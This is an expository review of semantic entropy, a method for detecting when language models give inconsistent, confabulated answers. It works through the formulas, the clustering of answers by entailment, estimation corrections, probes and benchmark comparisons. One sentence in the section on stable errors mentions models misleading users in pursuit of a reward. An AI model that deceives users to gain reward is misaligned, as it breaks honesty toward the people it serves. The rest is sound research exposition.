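Yang and colleagues also compared the trained forecasts with methods that need finished answers. On mathematics, Qwen3-4B scored 0.80 after reinforcement learning and used about 151 tokens per question to make its choice. Without any training, agreement among five complete answers scored 0.78 and semantic entropy over five answers scored 0.75.

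## How semantic entropy is computed

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues revised the calculation in 2024 and extended it to longer texts. Neither version requires correct answers, retraining, or examples of the model's past mistakes.

### From ten answers to one number

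Farquhar and colleagues ask the model for "a single brief but complete sentence" and sample ten answers at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. They draw each token from at most the 50 most likely tokens, excluding the least likely ones that make up the last 10% of the probability.

The temperature must be high enough that the answers vary and rarer meanings appear, but low enough that the answers still make sense. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many answers to questions about a passage were nonsensical combinations of words from that passage. They also tried up to 20 answers per question and found no significant gain beyond ten.

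The software then groups the answers by meaning, starting with the first answer in a group of its own. It compares each later answer with the first member of every existing group, adds the answer to a group if the two mean the same thing, and starts a new group if none match.

The probability of a meaning c is the total probability of all the wordings s that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those totals:

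P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over the wordings s of c

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over the meanings c

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of the three wordings is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, so the two meanings have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", all three answers would have different meanings and both entropies would be 0.94.

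A model can express each meaning in more ways than anyone could list, so the software adds up the probabilities of only the wordings it sampled. Farquhar and colleagues also correct for length by averaging over the tokens (length normalisation). The totals are then no longer true probabilities. For example, two answers with an average of 0.8 each would give their group a total of 1.6. The software therefore divides each group's total by the sum over all groups, so that the results add up to one, before it computes the entropy.

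Length normalisation can change which meaning looks more likely. Suppose two answers have different meanings, and one has three tokens with probability 0.6 each while the other has twenty tokens with probability 0.9 each. The shorter answer gets 64% of the combined weight without normalisation and 40% with it.

Kuhn and colleagues interpret the correction as assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. In their experiments, the correction had a large effect on questions about passages, where answers vary in length, and none on trivia questions, where the reference answers are a few words at most. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) tested the method with and without the correction in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* and found neither version clearly better.

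The 2023 paper estimated the entropy by averaging −ln P over the groups without weighting them, while the 2024 version weights each group by its probability. In the Paris example, the unweighted average is 1.20 instead of 0.33, because the 10% meaning counts as much as the 90% one.

For chatbots with hidden token probabilities, Farquhar and colleagues offer a discrete variant that only counts answers. The probability of a meaning is then simply its share of the sample. Suppose ten differently worded answers to the question about the cancer drug sotorasib fall into three groups:

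| Meaning | Answers | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| A different protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The discrete semantic entropy is 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Grouping the answers by wording instead would put each of the ten in its own group and give an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats. This is the maximum for ten answers, and a model that named ten different proteins would also get it.

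Semantic entropy depends on the sizes of the groups as well as their number. Ten answers split into groups of 8, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.64, while ten split 4, 3 and 3 have an entropy of 1.09.

The score also applies to the question as a whole, so a user who received G12D would get the same warning, a score of 0.90, as one who received the correct answer, G12C.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the discrete variant, which uses counts, gives almost the same distribution over meanings as the variant based on token probabilities. The probabilities helped mainly when the sample happened to include a very rare meaning, because they gave it less weight.

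### Deciding whether two answers mean the same

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The method treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other. The comparison has to include the question, because a short answer like "Paris" is a full statement only when read with it. As an answer to "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris".

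Kuhn and colleagues use DeBERTa, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, for this judgment. Its developers had trained this version on pairs of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The software puts the question before each answer and runs the pair through the model in both directions. Farquhar and colleagues also tried general-purpose chatbots, using a prompt that includes the question "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" and the same three options for the reply. For sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5, whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

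Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa against 300 hand-labelled examples from each of their two question sets. Its accuracy was about 93% on trivia and 95% on questions about passages. It fell to 61% on the garbled answers produced at temperature 1.5.

McCabe and colleagues ran a harder test, using 131 questions that each have several correct answers, such as naming a piece by Beethoven. GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times, and a person sorted the answers by meaning. When the person found several meanings, a newer DeBERTa model and a prompted GPT-4o-mini each agreed with the person on about 85% of pairs of answers. When the person found only one meaning, DeBERTa agreed on 89% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 80%. GPT-4o-mini therefore wrongly separated a fifth of the pairs in these single-meaning cases, which overstates uncertainty. Wrongly merging answers with different meanings understates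 it and can hide a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues give an example of a false alarm, in which they asked Llama 2 when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Of the resampled answers they show, one says 1998 and two say 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year, but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the software put them in separate groups. The discrete entropy of these three answers is 0.64, out of a maximum of 1.10. Semantic entropy flagged a confabulation even though every answer was right, while naive entropy did not flag one.

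Another example in the paper has the same structure but the opposite result. When asked which sector of construction refineries belong to, the model said "industrial" in some answers and "heavy industrial" in another. Strictly, "heavy industrial" entails "industrial" but not the reverse, yet the software grouped them together, and the paper counts this as a success. How finely answers should be distinguished depends on the question and who is asking. Someone compiling a timeline may need the exact day of the launch, while most people would be satisfied with the year.

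For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would solve the BSkyB problem, but it makes the grouping depend more on the order of the answers. Suppose the answers are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "3 March 1998". If "1998" comes first, both full dates match it and all three form one group, with an entropy of zero. If a full date comes first, the other full date contradicts it and starts a second group, so the entropy is 0.64.

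Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the order can matter even under the strict rule, because the judge makes mistakes, but they saw no noticeable problem in practice. Li and Du (2026) remove the dependence on order in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. They score how similar each pair of answers is, combining entailment with a general measure of sentence similarity, and let an answer belong partly to several groups. An answer like "1998" could then count towards both dates. However, someone has to choose the number of groups and how sharply to divide them.

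### Longer texts

A biography contains many claims, so two versions of it will rarely mean exactly the same. Resampling it sentence by sentence doesn't work either, because the model may write about the person's family in one version and about their career in the next. That variation shows uncertainty about what to mention, not about the facts. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turn each claim into questions:

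1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving away its specifics.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The software groups these three answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy of the four.
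5. It averages the entropies of the six questions to get a score for the claim.

They tried this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of them false.

Suppose a biography claims that a woman studied chemistry at Leeds, and one of six questions about the claim asks where she studied. If the three new answers are Leeds, York and Hull, they and the original "Leeds" form groups of 2, 1 and 1, with an entropy of 1.04. If the other five questions ask about her subject and every answer is chemistry, their entropies are zero. The claim's average is then only 0.17, so averaging can make a claim with one doubtful detail look fairly safe.

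Including the original claim matters when the new answers agree with each other but not with the text. If all three answers are York, the entropy of the answers alone is zero, but adding the claim raises it to 0.56. Including the claim also helps catch questions that the model interpreted differently from the sense intended in the text.

Farquhar and colleagues call writing the questions the main source of errors, because the questions sometimes miss an obvious part of the claim. They run the prompt twice, generating three questions each time, to cover more of the claim.

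GPT-4 also often declined to answer. If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the software gives that question the maximum entropy. Without this rule, refusals could form one large group and be mistaken for confidence.

The procedure requires a lot of computation. Checking each claim means generating three new answers to each of six questions, or 18 answers in total. The biographies contain about seven claims on average, so checking one biography takes nearly 130 extra answers.

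### What ten answers miss

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that sampling increases the computation for each query five to ten times, even for a single sentence. Comparing the answers adds less. Ten answers need between nine comparisons, if they all have the same meaning, and 45, if they all differ, with each comparison made in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues note that one DeBERTa comparison takes less time than generating a single token with the main model. The comparisons would take more computation with a large chatbot as the judge.

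Entropy estimates from ten answers also tend to be too low. Suppose a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so that its semantic entropy is 0.33. The chance that all ten samples show the common answer, making the estimate zero, is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An estimate based on counting ten answers also cannot exceed 2.30, however many meanings the model could produce.

Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate the diversity of a forest from a small sample of animals. They call the total probability of the species they haven't seen the missing mass. The classic Good–Turing method estimates it by dividing the number of species seen exactly once by the sample size. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all.

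In the sotorasib example, one meaning out of ten answers appears once, so the estimated missing mass is 0.1 and the coverage C, the probability of the meanings already seen, is 0.9. A formula from ecology, the Chao–Shen estimator, uses this figure to correct the entropy:

H = −Σ C pᵢ ln(C pᵢ) / [1 − (1 − C pᵢ)ⁿ]

Here pᵢ is the share of answers with meaning i, and n is the number of answers. Multiplying pᵢ by C reserves some probability for meanings that the sample missed. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with this reduced probability appears at least once in n answers. That chance is smaller for rare meanings, so dividing by it gives them more weight, which compensates for similarly rare meanings that did not appear. For groups of 6, 3 and 1 answers, the corrected entropy is 1.06 instead of 0.90.

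The formula fails if all ten answers differ in meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. If no meaning appears exactly once, the estimated coverage is 100%, which may be too optimistic. McCabe and colleagues add a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers. Their hybrid method normally uses the larger estimate, but uses the second when all the answers differ.

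To test these corrections, they treated the probability-based semantic entropy of 100 answers as the true value and measured how much the estimates from ten answers differed from it. The table shows the mean squared error for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

| Questions | Plain count | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (general knowledge) | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
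| Several correct answers | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 1.68 | 1.06 | 0.80 |

A mean squared error of 1.68 corresponds to a typical error of 1.3 nats, more than half the maximum of 2.30 nats for ten answers. The hybrid method had the lowest error for all five models on all four sets of questions, but its error on the biomedical questions still corresponds to 0.9 nats. The estimate that uses token probabilities was also too low, by about as much as the plain count.

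McCabe and Huang (2026) explain in *SENECA* that no unbiased estimator of entropy exists in general, and that methods with less bias often vary more from sample to sample. Their method tries values for the missing mass until it finds one where a distribution with that much missing mass would be expected to leave the same amount unseen.

Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose another correction, SHADE, in *Mind the Unseen Mass*. It estimates the missing mass from the numbers of meanings seen once and twice. For the sotorasib answers this gives 0.06, compared with 0.1 from the simpler rule. SHADE also makes a second estimate of the number of meanings, from a graph that links answers according to how strongly they entail each other. When coverage is high, it averages the two estimates, giving most of the weight to the first. When coverage is low, it uses a formula that stays close to the larger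 estimate, since the sample has probably missed some meanings. It then converts the result into an entropy with a formula similar to Chao–Shen.

With five answers per question, SHADE's estimate of the number of meanings was off by 2.9 on average, compared with 4.2 for counting the groups. SHADE also detected wrong answers slightly better than plain entropy, with an average AUROC of 0.694 compared with 0.671. With ten answers, SHADE still estimated the number of meanings better than counting did, but plain entropy was better at detecting wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.705 compared with 0.694.

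These differences in AUROC are too small to support a firm conclusion. The paper lists plain entropy and discrete semantic entropy as separate methods, and their scores differ by more than either of these differences, even though the paper's own definitions make them the same calculation. Still, it makes sense that a better estimate of entropy might not detect errors better. A correction that raises every question's entropy by a similar amount removes the bias but leaves the order of the questions, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

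### Getting by with fewer answers

With only two answers, discrete semantic entropy is either zero, if they have the same meaning, or 0.69, if they don't. Ciosek and colleagues use a Bayesian method to better estimate entropy from a small sample. The method starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and updates their plausibility with each new answer. The estimate is the average entropy of these distributions, weighted by their plausibility.

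The starting belief is a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a set of probabilities. In effect, it gives each of K possible meanings a small number α of imaginary answers before the sampling begins. If N real answers include cⱼ with meaning j, the expected entropy is

E[H] = ψ(1 + Kα + N) − Σ [(α + cⱼ) / (Kα + N)] ψ(α + cⱼ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth curve close to the logarithm. Suppose two meanings are possible, α is 1 and the first two answers agree. The plain count gives an entropy of zero, but the Bayesian estimate is 0.46, since two answers are weak evidence that a model always says the same thing. If ten answers agree, the estimate falls to 0.25.

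The method also uses the probability that the model gave each answer. A meaning must be at least as probable as all its distinct wordings in the sample combined, so the software rules out any distribution that makes it less probable. If a single wording has probability 0.95 and only two meanings are possible, the entropy can't be higher than 0.20. The method can therefore produce a useful estimate from just one answer.

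The number of possible meanings is usually unknown. Ciosek and colleagues sample 100 answers to each of 200 training questions, use them to estimate how often each number of meanings occurs, and average over the possible numbers. The training questions don't need answer keys, but they do require extra sampling that ordinary semantic entropy doesn't.

The method also measures how uncertain its estimate is. The software can keep sampling answers until that uncertainty falls below a chosen level, so it samples few answers for easy questions and more for hard ones. With this rule, Ciosek and colleagues needed 41% fewer answers on average to match the AUROC of the 2024 method.

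The Bayesian method's advantage is greatest when there are very few answers. For a small Llama 3.2 model on trivia, with the same number of answers for every question, the Bayesian method had an AUROC of 0.768 with two answers, and the discrete variant had 0.699. With five answers, the figures were 0.792 and 0.775. The Bayesian method needs the probability of each answer, so unlike the corrections for unseen meanings, it doesn't work with chatbots that return only text.

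### Reading the entropy from a hidden state

Kossen and colleagues train a small classifier, called a semantic entropy probe, to predict whether a question's semantic entropy is high or low. Its input is a single hidden state, the list of numbers that one layer of the language model produces for one token. Once trained, the probe makes this prediction without repeated sampling.

To train a probe, the researchers have the model write its most likely answer to each of many questions, and store a hidden state. They then sample ten more answers to each question at temperature 1 and compute their discrete semantic entropy. They split the questions into a high-entropy and a low-entropy group, choosing the threshold that makes the entropies within each group as close together as possible. The probe is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight, adds up the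 results and converts the sum into a probability that the entropy is high.

The hidden state can come from the end of the answer or from the last token of the question, before the model has written anything. The second option resembles P(IK), the forecast that Kadavath and colleagues trained a model to make. But training a model to predict P(IK) requires answers marked right or wrong, while training a semantic entropy probe uses only how much the answers vary, so the probe's training questions don't need known answers.

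Probes that read the end of a short answer distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and the questions. Probes that read only the question did slightly worse. Some of the highest figures came from a Llama 2 model on biomedical questions, probably because many of those questions ask for a yes or no. This leaves few possible meanings, so a probe can do well just by recognising the type of question.

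Another experiment suggests that probes detect more than that. The same Llama 2 model answered trivia questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The passage raised the model's accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, mostly around 0.9 without the passage, also fell, although the probe had been trained without passages.

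Kossen and colleagues also trained probes to predict directly whether an answer was right. On questions like those in training, the two kinds of probe detected errors about equally well. On a set of questions not used to train either kind, the semantic entropy probes scored 0.08 to 0.11 higher in AUROC for short answers, and 0.02 and 0.06 higher for full sentences from two larger models. This may be because a probe trained on correctness learns which topics the model is weak on, which doesn't carry over to new topics. Neither kind matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples, so probes are most useful where sampling would take too much compute.

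A hidden state may also contain signs of uncertainty that do not appear in the answers. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that information disappears at each step from hidden states to token probabilities to meanings. In their example, a very small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question in every sample. The semantic entropy was low, but the model's hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. A semantic entropy probe would not be trained to detect that signal, because such a question would have a low-entropy label in its training data.

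## How well semantic entropy finds wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues published the best-known test of semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024, using six open models: Llama 2 Chat (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon Instruct (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral Instruct (7 billion). Semantic entropy was clearly better than the alternatives at finding wrong answers. Later tests have mostly given lower scores, partly because researchers mark answers differently and partly because models sometimes give the same wrong answer every time.

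### The 2024 tests

Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge from Wikipedia, biomedicine, real Google searches and primary-school mathematics problems. Some sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers left the passages out because the models made too few mistakes with them. GPT-4 marked each model's best answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set.

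| Method | What it needs | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | ten sampled answers and their token probabilities | 0.790 |
| P(True) | sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | ten sampled answers and their token probabilities | 0.691 |
| Trained classifier | a hidden state and graded training answers | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, so its lead does not depend on any single model. The discrete variant, which needs only the answers, performed about as well. The classifier did worse on kinds of questions it had not been trained on, while semantic entropy needs no training. P(True) improved as models grew, and the paper suggests it may become more competitive in very capable models.

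These tests count every wrong answer, including stable errors, which semantic entropy is not meant to find. The researchers therefore treat the scores as a lower limit on how well it detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must be a main category of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a classifier that could in principle learn to detect other kinds. That inference is weak, since a simple classifier trained on a few hundred examples may just be a poor detector.

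The AUROC gives firmer evidence that wrong answers from these models often varied between samples. If all ten samples repeat a wrong answer, its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, so it can at best tie with a right answer, and a tie counts as half a win. If a share s of the errors is like this, AUROC cannot exceed 1 − s/2. An average of 0.790 means that s was at most 42% on average, so the samples disagreed on at least 58% of the errors, though mistakes in grouping the answers may have caused some of that disagreement.

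The other test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, in which 45 of 150 claims were false. The researchers compared discrete semantic entropy with two ways of asking GPT-4 directly. One asked whether a claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), showed GPT-4 the newly sampled answers, asked ten times whether the original was true, and took the share of "yes" replies. Semantic entropy had the highest AUROC and AURAC, which suggests that GPT-4's uncertainty showed more clearly in how its answers varied than in its replies to a direct question.

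Semantic entropy gave the best accuracy on the remaining claims until the system had refused the most doubtful 20%, after which P(True) was slightly more accurate. Anyone who wanted a nearly error-free biography would have to refuse more than 20%, because that removes only 30 claims, and even a perfect detector would leave 15 false claims among the remaining 120. With only 150 claims in total, though, a small advantage for either method could be due to chance.

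### Later tests on newer models

*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B on English trivia and Chinese factual questions. Abbasli and colleagues included semantic entropy in their systematic review, using ten answers per question from two open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In the table of AUROC scores below, the first two rows come from *Semantic Energy* and the other three from the review.

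| Model | Trivia | Second question set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.696 | 0.716 (Chinese factual questions) |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 0.751 | 0.774 (Chinese factual questions) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.542 | 0.577 (Google searches) |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.559 | 0.510 (Google searches) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.624 | 0.603 (Google searches) |

For GPT-5.2, the review compared semantic entropy with stated confidence, which the model chose from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.595 on trivia and 0.648 on the Google searches. Semantic entropy, which required sampling ten answers, was slightly better than stated confidence on one set and worse on the other. For Mistral, semantic entropy did worse on both sets than the probability of a single answer's tokens, which had AUROCs of 0.621 and 0.633.

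Semantic entropy's fall to 0.559 on trivia with the later Mistral model probably has more to do with the test than with the model. In the 2024 tests, every model family averaged at least 0.78, including an earlier Mistral model of the same size. These figures are therefore doubtful evidence that semantic entropy works badly on newer models.

One possible cause is how the review converts entropy into confidence. The review divides the entropy by the logarithm of the number of meanings in the sample and subtracts the result from one. If ten answers split evenly between two meanings, the entropy is 0.69 and the confidence is zero. Ten answers with ten different meanings also get zero. The sample of answers about the cancer drug sotorasib, split 6, 3 and 1, has a higher entropy than the even split, 0.90, but also a higher confidence, 0.18. The conversion can therefore reverse how two questions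 rank, which would change the AUROC if the review calculated it from these confidences.

The review also shows that calibration can improve greatly while ranking gets worse. On the Google searches, semantic entropy reduced Mistral's ECE from 0.328 to 0.023, but its AUROC fell from 0.633 to 0.510. The confidences matched the model's accuracy on average but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

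### How marking changes the scores

Another likely cause is how Abbasli and colleagues marked answers in their review. They appear to have counted an answer as right if its BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences it shares with the reference answer, reached 0.3. They warn that BLEU is sensitive to length. Llama 3.1's trivia answers had an average BLEU score of only 0.041, so many correct but wordy answers may have been marked wrong.

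Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that Kuhn and colleagues used a similar rule in 2023. They accepted an answer if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps. If the reference answer is "KRAS G12C", the wrong answer "KRAS G12D" shares one word out of two, so it scores 0.5 and passes. The correct sentence "The drug acts on a mutant form of the KRAS protein known as G12C" contains both words, but it is fourteen words long, so it scores 0.25 and fails.

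Random marking errors pull the measured AUROC towards 0.5. For example, suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.79 on 60 right and 40 wrong answers, and the judge mistakenly marks 30 of the right answers wrong at random. The answers marked wrong now include 40 real errors and 30 correct answers, which the detector ranks no lower on average than the other correct answers. The measured AUROC is then (4/7) × 0.79 + (3/7) × 0.5, or about 0.67.

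But marking mistakes are not always random. If the judge tends to mark long answers as wrong, any detector that gives long answers low confidence will look better than it is. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues found signs of this in *The Illusion of Progress* (2025). When they replaced ROUGE with a language model as judge, the scores of several established detectors fell by up to 45.9%. A detector that used only the length of an answer could rival much more complicated methods.

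Even the ranking of methods can depend on how answers are marked. Chen and colleagues reproduce results in which changing the threshold for a correct answer changes which method comes out ahead. For the 2024 results, Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 to mark sentence-length answers and checked its marks against human judgments, which is better than a word-overlap rule. Small differences between methods in other papers are less trustworthy when answers were marked by counting shared words.

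### Wrong answers that never change

The choice of questions matters as much as the choice of judge. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The table compares the AUROC of P(True), semantic entropy and a probe that reads the model's hidden state.

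| Model | P(True) | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy was only slightly better than guessing. This is expected from its definition, because a model that has absorbed a misconception will tend to repeat it. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such errors from their idea of confabulation, along with systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model misleads its user in pursuit of a reward. They think these errors have different causes and need different remedies.

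The probe's high scores suggest that the hidden states contain some sign of the error, but the comparison favours the probe. It learned from answers labelled right or wrong, and the answers it was given came from the researchers instead of the model. Semantic entropy uses no labels and gives one score per question, so it cannot distinguish a true answer from a false one to the same question. The probe also learned something specific to TruthfulQA, since its average AUROC on three other question sets was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. Training on several sets at once raised the average to at least 0.73 for the instruction-tuned models, but this requires more labelled answers.

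Misconceptions are an extreme case, but models also make stable errors on ordinary questions. Ma and colleagues looked separately at questions where all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was zero. Their results imply the following error rates on those questions.

| Model | Chinese factual questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 44% | 25% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | 23% | 14% |

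A user who trusted every unanimous answer would therefore be wrong between one time in seven and almost one time in two. Among unanimous answers, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 because they all have the same score.

Semantic entropy is worse at finding wrong answers in some models than in others. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) sampled five answers to each question from several very small models. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters had almost no semantic entropy on any of five question sets, yet its accuracy on them was only 40% to 65%. Each set had at most 50 questions, but chance is unlikely to explain so many errors.

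Ma and colleagues try to recover a signal from unanimous answers with a method they call semantic energy. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so two tokens with logits of 20 and 18 get the same probabilities as two tokens with logits of 12 and 10. Semantic energy uses the logits themselves, on the theory that models give higher ones in situations they have seen often in training. It groups the answers by meaning as before, then averages the negative logits over the tokens in a group, so a lower result means more confidence.

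On questions with unanimous answers, semantic energy raised AUROC from 0.5 to between 0.59 and 0.67, a real improvement that still leaves it a weak detector. Over all questions, its AUROC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher than that of semantic entropy. The paper acknowledges that training doesn't constrain the overall size of logits, so they behave like a measure of confidence only because of how developers initialise and regularise the network. The method needs access to logits, so it can't be used on many commercial chatbots.

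A model can also be confident about every token in an answer and still give a different answer when sampled again. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) measured the entropy of each next-token distribution within single answers from four open models. This measure worked fairly well overall (AUROC 0.757), but the signal reversed for citations. Invented citations had lower entropy than real ones, probably because a citation's format is easy to continue and the details of a real one are harder to retrieve. Semantic entropy might still detect an invented citation if a new sample gave a different author or year, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same researcher.

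### The charge that it is only clustering

In a position paper for the ICML machine learning conference, Chen and colleagues argue that semantic entropy and most other ways of measuring a model's uncertainty are just clustering, which means sorting items into groups by similarity without knowing the correct groups in advance. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning. Another family of methods links similar answers in a graph and estimates the number of meanings from the pattern of links. Neither method uses any facts from outside the model, so both can measure how closely the answers agree but not whether they are true.

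The paper makes the same criticism of P(True), but less convincingly. Its evidence is a plot in which the model's hidden states form separate clusters for high and low values of P(True). But the model computes P(True) from those hidden states, so one would expect some separation even if P(True) were unrelated to whether the answer is correct.

Another of its results fits poorly with the claim that all these methods are versions of the same thing. Using Qwen2.5-32B on science questions, Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. They measured overlap as the number of questions on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap between semantic entropy and P(True) was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 for two random lists of that length. For the most uncertain 30%, it was 0.23, compared with 0.18 for random lists. Chen and colleagues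 take this disagreement as a sign that the scores are unreliable. It could also mean that the methods catch different errors, in which case combining them might work better than using either alone.

Chen and colleagues also answer several objections, including that a measure of uncertainty should reflect what the model believes, so high confidence in a falsehood is a fault in the model and not in the measure. They accept the distinction for research, but reply that people use these scores to decide whether to rely on an answer, and that researchers already judge the methods by AUROC, which compares the scores with the truth. This is a fair reply to anyone who presents semantic entropy as a general detector of hallucinations. It has less force against the 2024 paper, which states openly that the method does not guarantee factual answers.

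A more practical objection is that agreement among samples usually goes with correctness, as the AUROC scores show. The authors respond that easy cases dominate those scores and that the correlation fails on confident errors, which are the most dangerous. Their objection to relying on the average score is sound, but a detector that misses some errors can still be useful. How useful it is depends on how many of the wrong answers vary from sample to sample.

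In the following invented example of this dependence, each model answers 1,000 questions, and the detector flags every wrong answer that varies, along with 100 right answers.

| | Model with mostly varying errors | Model with mostly stable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that vary | 180 | 20 |
| Wrong answers that repeat | 120 | 80 |
| Accuracy before refusing flagged answers | 70% | 90% |
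| Accuracy afterwards | 83% | 91% |

The detector removes more than half of the first model's errors but also discards 100 good answers. For the second model, it discards the same number of good answers to remove only 20 errors, which is hardly worthwhile. The 2024 models resembled the first model, since at least 58% of their errors came with disagreement between sampled answers. Tan and colleagues found that errors that vary between samples become rarer as models grow, which suggests a move towards the second. Farquhar and colleagues expect confabulations to persist even in more capable models, because there will always be subjects on which people can't reliably supervise them. An AUROC of 0.624 for GPT-5.2 doesn't settle the question, given the doubts about marking, and it is compatible with up to three quarters of the errors being stable.

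In Mudgal's experiments, a small model passed a question to a stronger one whenever its semantic entropy was high. This raised average accuracy by 26 percentage points for SmolLM2, a model with 360 million parameters. Part of the gain came from using the stronger model, which answered 80% of the questions in one set. With Gemma 3, whose wrong answers hardly varied, the same procedure lowered average accuracy by 3 points.

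The position paper proposes a stricter test, which counts how many errors a detector catches when it is set to raise a false alarm on fewer than 0.1% of right answers. Semantic entropy would do badly, since no threshold can flag a unanimous wrong answer without also flagging the unanimous right ones. The test also needs far more data than usual, because with 400 questions and 200 right answers, a single false alarm is already a rate of 0.5%.

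Chen and colleagues also want researchers to report how a detector performs over a range of settings. If the temperature is close to zero, every sample is the same and AUROC falls to 0.5, so a good result at one temperature is weak evidence of how well the method will work at others. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method was not particularly sensitive to sampling details, but a company that runs its chatbot at a low temperature would have to generate separate samples at a higher temperature to use the method.

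The paper's main remedy is to tie uncertainty to graded answers. Conformal prediction, for instance, uses them to build sets of candidate answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. A method that often gives high confidence to false answers needs larger sets to reach that rate, so its mistakes show up in the size of the sets. But someone must supply correct answers to similar questions, and semantic entropy was appealing because it didn't need them.

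### When the repeated answer is a refusal

Low entropy can also mean the model has declined to answer. If all ten samples are versions of "I don't know", they form one group and the entropy is zero, just as if the model had given the same fact ten times. Training a model to admit ignorance can therefore lower its semantic entropy on the questions it knows least about.

Entropy falls gradually as refusals replace guesses. A model that guesses ten different answers has an entropy of 2.30. If training turns half of the guesses into refusals, the entropy falls to 1.50, and with nine refusals and one guess it is 0.33. A user who receives that one guess would see the same reassuring score as a user whose model gave the same answer nine times out of ten. The risk is smaller if the system shows the model's most likely reply, which would be the refusal.

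The Llama, Falcon and Mistral models in the 2024 tests rarely refused to answer. For GPT-4's biographies, Farquhar and colleagues identified refusals by phrases such as "unknown". This method is crude, because it would miss "I can't confirm that" and would mistake a correct answer for a refusal if the answer were that the cause of a disease is unknown.

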